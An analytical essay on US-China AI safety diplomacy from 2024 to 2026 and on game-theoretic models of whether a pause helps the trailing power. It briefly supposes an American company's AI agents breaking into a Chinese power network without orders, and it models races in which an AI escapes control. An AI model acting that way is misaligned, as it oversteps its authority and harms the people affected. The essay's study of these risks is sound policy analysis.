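American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Washington sent senior security officials and technical experts, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). Beijing sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips. The Economist attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks.

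McGuire's account is similar but milder, since he says only that the Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. The difference matters because a delegation can resent the controls and still want to talk about safety, while one that refuses to discuss safety until it gets chips is using the talks as leverage. American diplomats told The Economist that China has a habit of this, and cited its decision to end climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

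The stronger version deserves some caution because there is no detailed Chinese account to compare with these. If Beijing did set a condition in May, it made an exception later in 2024, when Xi and Biden reached their understanding on nuclear weapons while the export controls were still in force. China probably gave up little by agreeing, but it got no chips in return.

Former Biden officials also disagree about who wanted the Geneva talks. McGuire says Beijing had long sought such a dialogue. But Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China at the National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Americans "pushed hard" to get AI safety onto the presidents' agenda and at first got the "cold shoulder". According to Gewirtz, Chinese officials disliked holding such a conversation amid growing competition and new export controls. He says they agreed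 after concluding that the world expected leadership from the two strongest countries and that talking carried little risk for China.

Each account suits the person giving it, since Gewirtz's credits his administration with persuading a reluctant government and McGuire's supports his warning that dialogue serves Beijing's interests. The two men may also be describing different things. According to The Economist, China had been calling for international cooperation on AI since soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, but mostly through the UN. A government could want a forum where developing countries outnumber the West and still be unenthusiastic about a closed meeting with American security officials.

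If Gewirtz is right about the closed meeting, the hawks' argument doesn't explain how the meeting came about, because the leading power asked to talk about safety and the trailing power had to be persuaded. This would also help explain the behaviour The Economist describes, since a government that knows the other side wants a meeting has something to bargain with.

### The summits of 2026

Gewirtz thinks Anthropic's Mythos model made the Trump administration take talks with China on AI safety seriously. Trump and Xi had already agreed in South Korea in October 2025 to "work together" on AI, but the subject became prominent only before their summit in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The request may again have come from Washington. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that he thought the American side was pushing the topic, but stressed that he had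 no inside information.

*China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed after the Beijing summit to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance. They settled its form in September, when Xi visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official versions, which describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The texts are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese version keeps "AI".

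China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Presidents Xi and Trump had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). He did not mention limiting AI development.

The incident channel is meant to keep a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict, and it would not require either country to train a smaller model. Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power network without anyone having ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. A channel might help, depending on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

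The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Before their meeting, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech, he called AI "almost completely good" and said that people would have to be "very careful" with its bad elements.

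Xi told Trump that day that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches, and they did differ on global institutions, since China wants a worldwide framework and Trump rejects one. But the published account of Xi's remarks contains no request to slow AI, so Trump was not turning one down. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also wanted global rules, and had told the summit the day before that the lack of them was an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

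The most concrete result emerged a day later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. That would extend the nuclear understanding of 2024 to a much wider range of decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published the following week, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Bessent's phrase also leaves open what counts as "major" and how much a human must do to be involved.

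Before the meeting, Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This could improve safety on both sides, and it would relate more closely to frontier development than anything else on the agenda. But the two sides would be sharing testing methods without agreeing on a level at which developers would have to stop.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

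### Advisers who spoke of slowing down

The clearest Chinese call for a slowdown came from two people close to the state. At an event in the US Capitol in late April 2026, Xue Lan, a government adviser, and Zeng Yi, the head of an AI safety institute in Beijing, both called for global efforts to regulate AI development and even slow it, The Economist reports. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue said.

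They called for a global effort, which would include China. That could mean a matched slowdown or a mutual pause, but not an American pause alone. A hawk might still find their choice of audience telling, since a Chinese government trying to slow American laboratories would want the message heard in Washington.

It is also unclear how far they spoke for Beijing. Officials sometimes let advisers try out an idea before the government adopts it, and advisers sometimes speak because they have failed to persuade officials. Sheehan's account of Chinese policymaking suggests that the state was undecided, at least in 2025. That September, two organisations under the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of their framework on AI risks, which gave more prominence to misuse and loss of control. When Sheehan asked people involved what the change meant, they said these dangers were now on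 the agenda but "we don't know what we think about it".

The Economist goes further and writes that the advisers' message "chimes with Chinese policy". It says that Chinese diplomats have "floated" the idea of pausing AI development, but doesn't say which diplomats, when, or what kind of pause. The official proposals support its claim that China wants global standards and human control. If the diplomats did raise a pause, Beijing has not repeated the idea in any of the proposals or summit statements described here, where other governments could take it up.

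### Which charge fits

Sorted by kind, the requests and results look like this:

| Proposal or meeting | Limits on frontier development | Limits on particular uses | Sharing and access | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | None, but asks for testing and human control | Disinformation, interference, terrorism; caution with military AI | Equal rights, open source, no "technological monopolies" | UN body |
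| Action plan, July 2025 | None, but asks for risk assessment and testing | Misuse, in general terms | More computing power, shared data, joint laboratories | UN panel and dialogue, common standards |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025 and 2026 | None | None among its listed functions | Open source, wider access to AI | The organisation itself |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | None, but asks for measures against loss of control | Abuse and malicious use | Open source, training, no "overstretching" of national security | Global framework, with a role for the UN |
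| Beijing and Washington summits, May and September 2026 | None | Misuse, according to Wang Yi | None in the published AI results | Dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | None | Military decisions without a human, according to Bessent | None in the published AI results | More communication |

Dodge and Hochberg's charge that Beijing wants to slow everyone else down fits these requests worst, since none of the official proposals asks for a limit on training or computing power. Beijing may want to build institutions first and propose limits later, but this would be a strange way to slow others down, since one of the institutions has no American members and China wants the other to work by consensus.

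Beijing may also have a reason not to ask for a slowdown. Like McGuire, Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a stronger counterpart, The Economist reports. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made officials wary of any deal that might slow China's development or lock it into second place, and a mutual pause could do both.

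The charge that China would sign a treaty and then break it is harder to judge, because China has not proposed terms specific enough to violate. Its proposals also do not offer inspections of Chinese laboratories. One would expect this from a government that meant to cheat, but also from one that had no strict treaty in mind.

Wong and Fedasiuk's charge that Beijing wants authority over global rules fits much better. In nearly every proposal, China has asked for new institutions, common standards and a larger voice for developing countries, and it has put one of the institutions in Shanghai. Its support for UN bodies is ambiguous evidence, since a government that believed in international cooperation would ask for them too.

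McGuire's charge that Beijing wants access to American technology also broadly fits the record. China has objected to technology barriers in all its major proposals, and if The Economist's sources are right, it made their removal a condition for discussing safety in Geneva. Yet it has held its companies back from buying the American chips on offer, which Gewirtz attributes to a fear of giving Washington leverage. Beijing seems to want the restrictions lifted without becoming dependent on American suppliers.

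The events around the Shenzhen summit leave McGuire's reading open. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Three days later Xi still asked Trump for more communication on AI safety. If Beijing cared only about chips, it might have made the talks conditional on withdrawing the new rules. But the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing was protecting its relationship with Trump because it badly needed to stop further export controls. On her account, staying friendly was itself a way to get access to chips, and AI safety was one of the easier subjects to be friendly about.

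## Whether a slowdown helps the side that is behind

Beijing has not officially proposed that American laboratories slow down, but a slowdown might still help China, whoever asked for it. The hawks' second premise, that restraint sets back the leading power more than the trailing power, is less certain than it sounds, because the trailing power gets much of its speed in AI development from the leader.

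### Own research and diffusion

A follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower continues its own research as before but gains less and less from diffusion as it runs out of advances to copy.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes American regulations in *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposals rely on the idea that slowing American development would also slow China's. The post puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and fewer American algorithms to use. It gives no calculation for the one-year estimate.

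Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns the idea into a model. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the paper is a single-author working paper. In it, the follower's speed at any moment is

dF_B/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B).

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a, grows at the rate γ as the follower gets more chips, and rises further with φ, the help that researchers get from better AI. The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month and stops if the follower gets ahead. Compute doubles every six months in the model, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every twelve months.

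If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a, the time it needs to catch a halted leader is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × gap ÷ a.

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader halts. Suppose the follower is six months behind and u is 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80% of its progress. Under this formula, it would close 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By then, its progress would have slowed to a fifth of its original rate.

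In the full model, where own research accelerates, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, and a follower six months behind again needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. But Gan assumed the 12 months, taking both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates, and then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. That amount depends heavily on the lag. In the constant-speed version, a 12-month catch-up implies that diffusion supplies 94% of progress if the follower is four months behind, and 58% if it is eight months behind.

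The model is more informative about followers that rely less on copying. A follower with the leader's computing power and no diffusion would make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months. It would need less than six months because it would start with twice the compute the leader had at the same stage.

The table shows several followers, each six months behind when the leader halts. The compute column uses the model's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. The last two columns give the catch-up time if both sides first pause for a year or two while their chip stocks keep growing.

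| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Own research as if with this share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After a 12-month pause | After a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 2% | 12.0 | 8.61 | 5.74 |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 | 5.91 | 3.55 |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| None | 50% | 6.0 | 3.26 | 1.71 |
| None | 100% | 4.4 | 2.37 | 1.22 |

China's place in this table depends on how one counts chips. The fifty-to-one American advantage in chip production would put China in the first row, at about 12 months. The ratio is sixteen to one if rented chips are included, which would give about nine months, and seven to one if chips are counted by location, which would give about eight. So 12 months looks like the upper end of a plausible range.

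If Chinese companies rely mostly on American models to make progress, an American pause would leave the United States with the most time before China caught up, which is an awkward implication for some hawks. A pause is more dangerous if Chinese engineers can keep up mostly on their own.

The paper's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what either country can do. The scenario begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, so it only loosely fits a pause in 2026. Assuming a constant rate of diffusion is also a strong simplification, because companies can change how much they publish and how well they guard their models.

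### When only the leader slows down

A unilateral pause by the leader narrows the gap, as hawks argue. If the pause is shorter than the time its rival needs to catch up, the leader stays ahead, but by less. The AI Futures Project accepts a smaller lead for the sake of safety. It thinks the United States could slow its companies for a while and let them speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

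Supporters of a pause mostly ask for a treaty rather than a unilateral pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises an opponent who answers every treaty proposal with a warning about pausing alone. The complaint is fair when the proposal is a treaty, but the AI Futures Project's plan shows that some people would start without China.

A slowdown short of a halt might not let the follower catch up. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Because the leader has far more compute, it could cut the share it spends on making models more capable from the usual half to about 0.86% without losing the lead. If the leader cut that share to 0.5% and spent a quarter of its compute on safety research, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

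A leader that is barely ahead, however, could lose its lead through any mistake. A better measure of the lead is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader suddenly halted. In a full-speed race, this catch-up time never drops below 9.9 months. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety, it falls as low as 4.5 months.

The timing of the slowdown matters too. A cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe cuts the U.S. lead to 1.5 months, because it slows development most near the end, when models are most dangerous. A rule that raises safety research from 5% to 25% of compute doesn't change the lead if the chips come from serving customers, though companies would lose revenue.

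A leader that is overtaken can also still win the race. Gan considers a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower passes it after a year, but the leader is still the first to reach the end of the scenario, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The leader's compute doubles six times during the pause, so it covers the remaining stretch in under four months instead of 18. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy and moves at about an eighth of the speed the leader would manage at the same point.

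I would not offer this to a hawk as reassurance.

Under these assumptions, the follower would lead for about two years, and Gan notes that even a temporary lead could be valuable if a country found a way to use it. Another assumption is that American companies would keep buying chips at the same rate through three years without a new model.

### When both sides accept limits

A mutual pause keeps the gap the same if the pause covers copying as well as research. In Gan's version, both countries also stop adopting techniques that would make their models more capable. If a treaty banned new research but let the follower keep using what the leader had already published, the follower would continue to gain.

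If both countries had to stop at the same ceiling, the gap between them would close once the follower reached it. Until then, the follower would gain on the leader as it would if only the leader paused, so China would take about 8 to 12 months to catch up.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a treaty between the United States and China. Both countries would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, one reason Beijing might agree is that China is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

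A rising ceiling doesn't guarantee a tie, though. In the constant-speed version of the model, the gap settles at

(speed of the ceiling − speed of the follower's own research) ÷ δ,

or at zero if the ceiling rises more slowly than the follower can advance alone. A faster ceiling would leave the leader with part of its lead. Plan A would also publish all AI research, which should raise δ and shrink whatever gap remained.

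Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the two governments could agree on such terms. Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, and he thinks these are the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. The hawks are therefore right that a common ceiling would help the side that is behind. A compromise between these two deals may be possible, since the speed of the ceiling determines how much of the lead survives, but neither government could calculate the effect with much confidence.

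Gan doesn't work through the case in which both countries slow down equally, but the constant-speed equations cover it. If both did their own research at half the speed and copying remained as easy as before, the gap in capability would eventually halve. The lag in months would stay the same, because the gap and the leader's speed would both have halved. Whether China had gained would therefore depend on whether the lead was measured in test scores or in months.

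Incident reporting adds a little paperwork but otherwise doesn't affect the gap between the leading and trailing powers. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists it among "speed-orthogonal" measures, which neither speed up nor slow down development. Rules against particular uses of AI don't affect the gap in frontier models either, although they could matter a great deal to an army that had planned to rely on a forbidden use.

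### Computing power during a long pause

A mutual pause becomes harder to police as time passes. Both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that secretly resumed its research could move faster than it could have at the start. In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up in secret if it starts when the pause begins, 8.61 months if it starts a year later and 5.74 months if it starts after two years. If inspectors needed ten months to discover a secret programme, they would find one begun at the start of the pause in time, but the follower would overtake the leader before they found one begun a year later.

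More inspection could compensate, but Gan assumes that each country will pay for inspections only up to the value it gets from the agreement. With the payoffs chosen for the example, the agreement stops being worth its cost in month 18.9, when secret catch-up starts to take less than 6.89 months. Halving the cost of inspection delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

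These dates depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. They also assume that the leader would restart its own programme if it discovered a violation. In a variant where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, at least for the first six months. A trailing power that understood this could cheat without much fear of the leader's response, much as the sceptics on the AI risk forums imagined.

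The stockpile of chips also makes the end of a pause more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that under Plan A the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, that acceleration would be 25 times as fast as without a pause. If it collapsed in 2040, the acceleration would be about 600 times as fast.

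The United States would keep its large lead over China in chips through a slowdown if both countries' stocks grew at the same rate, but Plan A would shrink that lead. According to Forethought, the US share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%, reducing a ten-to-one advantage to less than two to one. With American algorithms public as well, China would be in a much stronger position if the agreement then broke down.

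China could gain from a treaty that did not cover chips. Astral Codex Ten points out that the United States is building AI while China is still developing the chips to build it with. A ban on new models would stop the American work but let China's chip development continue. According to the essay, China will probably compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and perhaps pull well ahead afterwards. The essay suggests that a fair treaty would have to start later, restrict Chinese chip development or compensate the United States in some other way.

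China would presumably develop those chips even without a treaty. A long pause would take away the United States' chance to use its advantage while it lasts. A pause of a year or two would take away little of that chance, but a ten-year pause could outlast the advantage. In Gan's main example, both countries' compute grows at the same rate, so the example does not cover this possibility. If China's compute grew faster, secret catch-up times would fall even more quickly.

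Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly. That would remove the main reason secret catch-up gets faster in Gan's model. It would also lock in China's disadvantage in chips, which Beijing would probably not welcome. But software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, so the follower might still gain from them.

### What safety rules would cost the American lead

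Most safety laws under discussion in the United States are much milder than a pause. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate their cost. He started with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, and put their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do similar work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

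One estimate puts the cost of testing at 1% of training costs, a figure suggested by people at AI companies, who said complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. It adds perhaps another 1% for a later round of laws requiring outside audits and chips that report their location. With both costs, an American model that could have been ten times as large as China's best would be about 9.8 times as large.

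That is a loss of about three days, using a rough conversion from compute to time based on the Institute for Progress's estimate. Chip policy looks far more important by the same conversion. Under the institute's projections for 2026, smuggling would shorten the US lead by over five months, and large legal sales would shorten it by more than seven additional months.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that the 1–2% figure holds only if safety work is strictly separable from everything else a company does, and that in practice "coordination friction" slows the whole organisation. Alexander replied on Strange Loop Canon that his 1% already included complexity, personnel and delay.

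The reply correctly describes what the figure includes, but the figure comes from asking some company employees. Expressing delay as a share of training costs can also hide its effect on the lead. If a safety review held up each new training run by a month, the United States could lose up to a month of its lead even if the review cost almost nothing.

Alexander considers the possibility that his estimate is too low by a factor of ten and that there are ten such burdens. Together they would roughly double the cost of training and halve the American advantage, a loss of a little over three months by the same conversion. That would be serious, but it would take rules far heavier than the ones he was assessing.

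He worries more about laws that burden the users of AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. Such a law barely affects the training of frontier models, but it could discourage many small organisations from using them, and he expects China to compete hardest in applications.

Alexander also thinks safety rules might widen the American lead by making models harder to steal. According to Gan, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's modeled catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it only to 13.5. California's SB 53 requires companies to report how they secure their unreleased models, but this falls far short of halving what leaks out.

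## Which side wants a pause in formal models

Catch-up times show how a slowdown would change the gap between two countries, but not whether either country would choose to slow down. Game theorists study such choices by listing what each side can do, putting a value on each outcome, and looking for stable outcomes, in which neither side could do better by changing course alone. Because the modellers choose the values themselves, no model can reveal what Beijing wants, but a model can show which terms and beliefs would make a trailing power want a pause.

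### Arming to prove strength

The model closest to the hawks' outlook predates the AI race and is about weapons in general. In *Arms Races and Arms Control: Modeling the Hawk Perspective* (2000), Kydd traces arms races to a conflict of interest between states combined with the possibility that at least one of them cannot bear the strain of higher military spending.

In the model, two states divide something they both want, such as a territory. State 1 demands a share and State 2 accepts or refuses. Both then arm, and State 1 makes a last demand before either can attack. Arms matter even if unused, because they change what each state could expect from a war. Suppose State 1 would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. If both states are indifferent to risk, State 1 will settle for any share above 50%, and State 2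 will let it have up to 70%. If State 1 arms until it would win 80% of the time, the range moves to between 70% and 90%. If State 1 holds only 60%, it can then insist on more.

If each state knew how rich the other was, both would foresee the outcome of a race, agree on a division and arm only enough to protect it. A race breaks out when State 2 doubts that State 1 is rich. State 1 makes the same opening demand whether it is rich or poor, State 2 refuses, and the build-up then reveals which it is. A rich State 1 arms heavily enough to get what it demanded, while a poor one arms only enough to keep what it has. If State 2 were more inclined to believe that State 1 was rich, it would give in, and a poor State 1's bluff would succeed.

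Neither state in the model can propose a truce, but the model suggests that a rival would interpret an offer as a sign of weakness. A state that can outspend its rival gives up much more leverage by offering to stop than one that is running out of money. A rival that recognises this should keep racing and raise its demands. A hawk would respond to Beijing's calls for AI restraint with roughly this argument.

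The same logic gives a weak state a good reason not to ask for restraint. Kydd's poor state hides its weakness by demanding as much as a rich one, so it would be odd for it to reveal that weakness by asking for a truce. Open pleas should come mainly from states whose weakness is already known, or from states strong enough not to worry about looking weak. China's weakness in AI is partly known, since its models' test scores are public. How long Beijing could keep paying for a race is much harder to see, and a plea for restraint might reveal something about that. But in 2025 China called for faster construction of data centres around the world, which one would not expect from a country running out of money for the race.

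Kydd concludes that arms control is hardest to achieve when states need it most, and that an arms race may even make war less likely because it reduces uncertainty about who is stronger. Hawks tend to like both conclusions, but the second is difficult to apply to AI. Weapons in Kydd's model harm nobody until a state decides to attack, whereas an AI race could end badly for both sides without any such decision.

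His states also arm only once, which doesn't fit a race that lasts years well. Fearon (2011) complains in *Arming and Arms Races* that formal models of arms races generally lack at least one of three features: real choices, the option of using the weapons, or arms that accumulate over several periods.

Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) studies competition over technology, which is closer to AI. In that model, the trailing state increases its effort as it falls further behind. If trailing powers behave this way, China's position would explain heavy spending on AI better than it explains calls for restraint.

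### A race that can end in disaster for both

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the danger that Kydd's model leaves out. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant tasks, and each can race or pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

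Five quantities determine the result:

- Δ is the capability gap, which is zero when the two states are level.
- σ is uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a given lead guarantees victory.
- W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 the loser does just as well.
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against the value of winning safely, which is set at 1.
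- s is safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a victory won by racing has a 15% chance of ending in disaster.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

If both states do the same thing, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

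A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/σ). Each state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [s′ × (1 − W) − (1 − s′) × C],

where s is its own safety and s′ is its rival's. Only the winner's safety matters, because only the winner's AI can escape control.

If both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. The leader remains as likely to get there first as it was before.

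If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) ÷ (1 − s) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1.

The rival's chance here is the one it has when both states pause. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and s = 0.85, the condition shrinks to

C ≥ 5.18 × (rival's chance of winning) − 1.

A similar formula, with 19.7 in place of 5.18, gives the point at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing. The table applies both formulas to two level states and to a leader and a follower 0.2 apart.

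| State | Chance of winning if both pause | Chance of winning if it alone races | C above which it pauses if its rival pauses | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either state, no gap | 50% | 82% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | 88% | 97% | Any C | 1.35 |
| Follower, gap of 0.2 | 12% | 38% | 3.56 | 16.4 |

Winning is worth 1 (W = 1), losing safely is worth 0, and disaster is worth −C. The follower pauses only if C is above 3.5, which means the gap between losing safely and disaster is more than three and a half times the gap between winning and losing safely.

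The two states differ because they would gain different amounts by racing alone. The follower would roughly triple its chance of winning. The leader would raise its chance by only nine percentage points and take on a 15% risk that its victory ends in disaster, which would leave it worse off even if disaster is no worse than losing.

When the gap between the two states is 0.2, both race if C is below 1.35. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If C is above 3.56, both pause. When the two states are level, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable if C is between 1.59 and 8.86, so each state needs to trust that the other will pause.

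The follower's threshold is sensitive to the other settings, falling from 3.56 to 2.19 if W is 0.7, which makes losing less painful, and to 1.57 if σ doubles to 0.2. A higher σ reduces the effect of the lead and the advantage of cutting corners. In the formula, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds superintelligence, even though the paper presents σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can.

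So far the model seems to contradict the hawks, since the leader is the one that pauses readily. But the follower's reluctance needs a closer look, because the thresholds measure the temptation to race while the other side stands still. They don't compare a mutual pause with a mutual race. On that comparison, both states prefer the pause whatever the value of C. With W = 1, each gains

(1 − s) × (its chance of winning + C).

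If C is 2, a mutual pause is worth 0.43 more to the leader than a mutual race, and 0.32 more to the follower. The leader gains more because it has more to lose if the race ends in disaster.

A follower in this position would sign an agreement to pause and then be strongly tempted to break it. That fits Dodge and Hochberg's charge that Beijing "intends to cheat" better than their charge that it wants to slow the leader down. The leader would also learn little from the follower's promises, because the follower wants the leader to pause whether or not it plans to keep its word. With C at 2, a follower that secretly races expects 0.21 if the leader pauses and −0.20 if the leader also races.

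### An agreement that shares the gains

A different side is reluctant if the agreement treats both states equally. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study devices on AI chips that could let one country prove to another how its chips have been used. In an appendix, they examine whether two rivals would enter an agreement built on such devices and when they would keep it.

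Their model is simpler. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side. Winning a race is worth more than that, and losing one is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state prefers the agreement if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (its chance of winning) < 1.

In the paper's main example, winning has a value of 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. A state then prefers the agreement unless it has at least a 74% chance of winning the race.

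Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, a figure Aarne and Petrie also mention. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, compared with 1 for the agreement, so it stays out. It would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%. The follower has a 20% chance of winning, so racing is worth only 0.27 to it, and it joins. Aarne and Petrie note that the follower could offer concessions to bring the leader in. Here, the concessions would have to make the agreement about 8% more valuable to the leader.

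This is much closer to the hawks' picture, in which the follower wants restraint and the leader has to give something up for it. Part of the contrast comes from treating defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. But the leader would be reluctant even without this assumption. If losing safely were worth 0.5 instead of 0, racing would be worth 0.63 to the follower and 1.17 to the leader. The follower would still join a pause, while the leader would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was at least 23%.

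Aarne and Petrie describe cooperation as keeping the current rough balance of power. But they assign cooperation a value of 1 for both sides, however far ahead one of them is, and they acknowledge that this "essentially assumes a very equal agreement". So in their model, a follower with a one-in-five chance of winning gets as much from the agreement as a leader with a four-in-five chance.

### How the division of the gains decides

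Changing the value of a pause in the first model allows a direct comparison with the second. Suppose that in Roussel and colleagues' example, with the gap at 0.2, a mutual pause gave each state half of the prize instead of 88% to the leader and 12% to the follower. The follower would then keep to the pause at any C, because racing alone could never bring it as much as half. The leader would keep to it only if C were above 2.2. The leader would therefore replace the follower as the reluctant side, although the danger, the gap and the temptation to cut corners are unchanged.

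Other divisions lie between these two. A state keeps to a pause if its share is worth at least what it could expect from racing alone. The next table gives the minimum shares for the same example.

| C | Smallest share the leader would accept | Smallest share the follower would accept | Leader's share under a pause that both would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 32% | None |
| 1 | 68% | 26% | 68% to 74% |
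| 2 | 53% | 21% | 53% to 79% |
| 3 | 39% | 15% | 39% to 85% |
| 4 | 24% | 9% | 24% to 91% |

If disaster is no worse than losing, the two minimum shares add up to more than the whole prize, so no division works. Some division works once C passes about 0.7. At a C of 1, the follower would break a pause that froze the ranking, and the leader would break one that split the gains equally. Both would keep to a pause that gave the leader about 70%. The terms matter less as C rises, and at a C of 4 a pause would hold whether it froze the ranking or split the gains equally.

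In practice nobody could divide superintelligence into percentages, but a rising ceiling like the one in Plan A is one way to roughly approximate such a division. Sharing the economic benefits of AI might be another.

The hawks' third premise was that China would gain from an agreement whether it complied or cheated. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the claim about cheating holds as long as C is below 3.56. The claim about complying is weaker, because although China would gain from a mutual pause, the United States would gain slightly more. The second premise, that restraint sets the leader back more than the follower, holds only if the agreement narrows the gap between them. A common ceiling would do that, but a pause that froze both countries in place would not.

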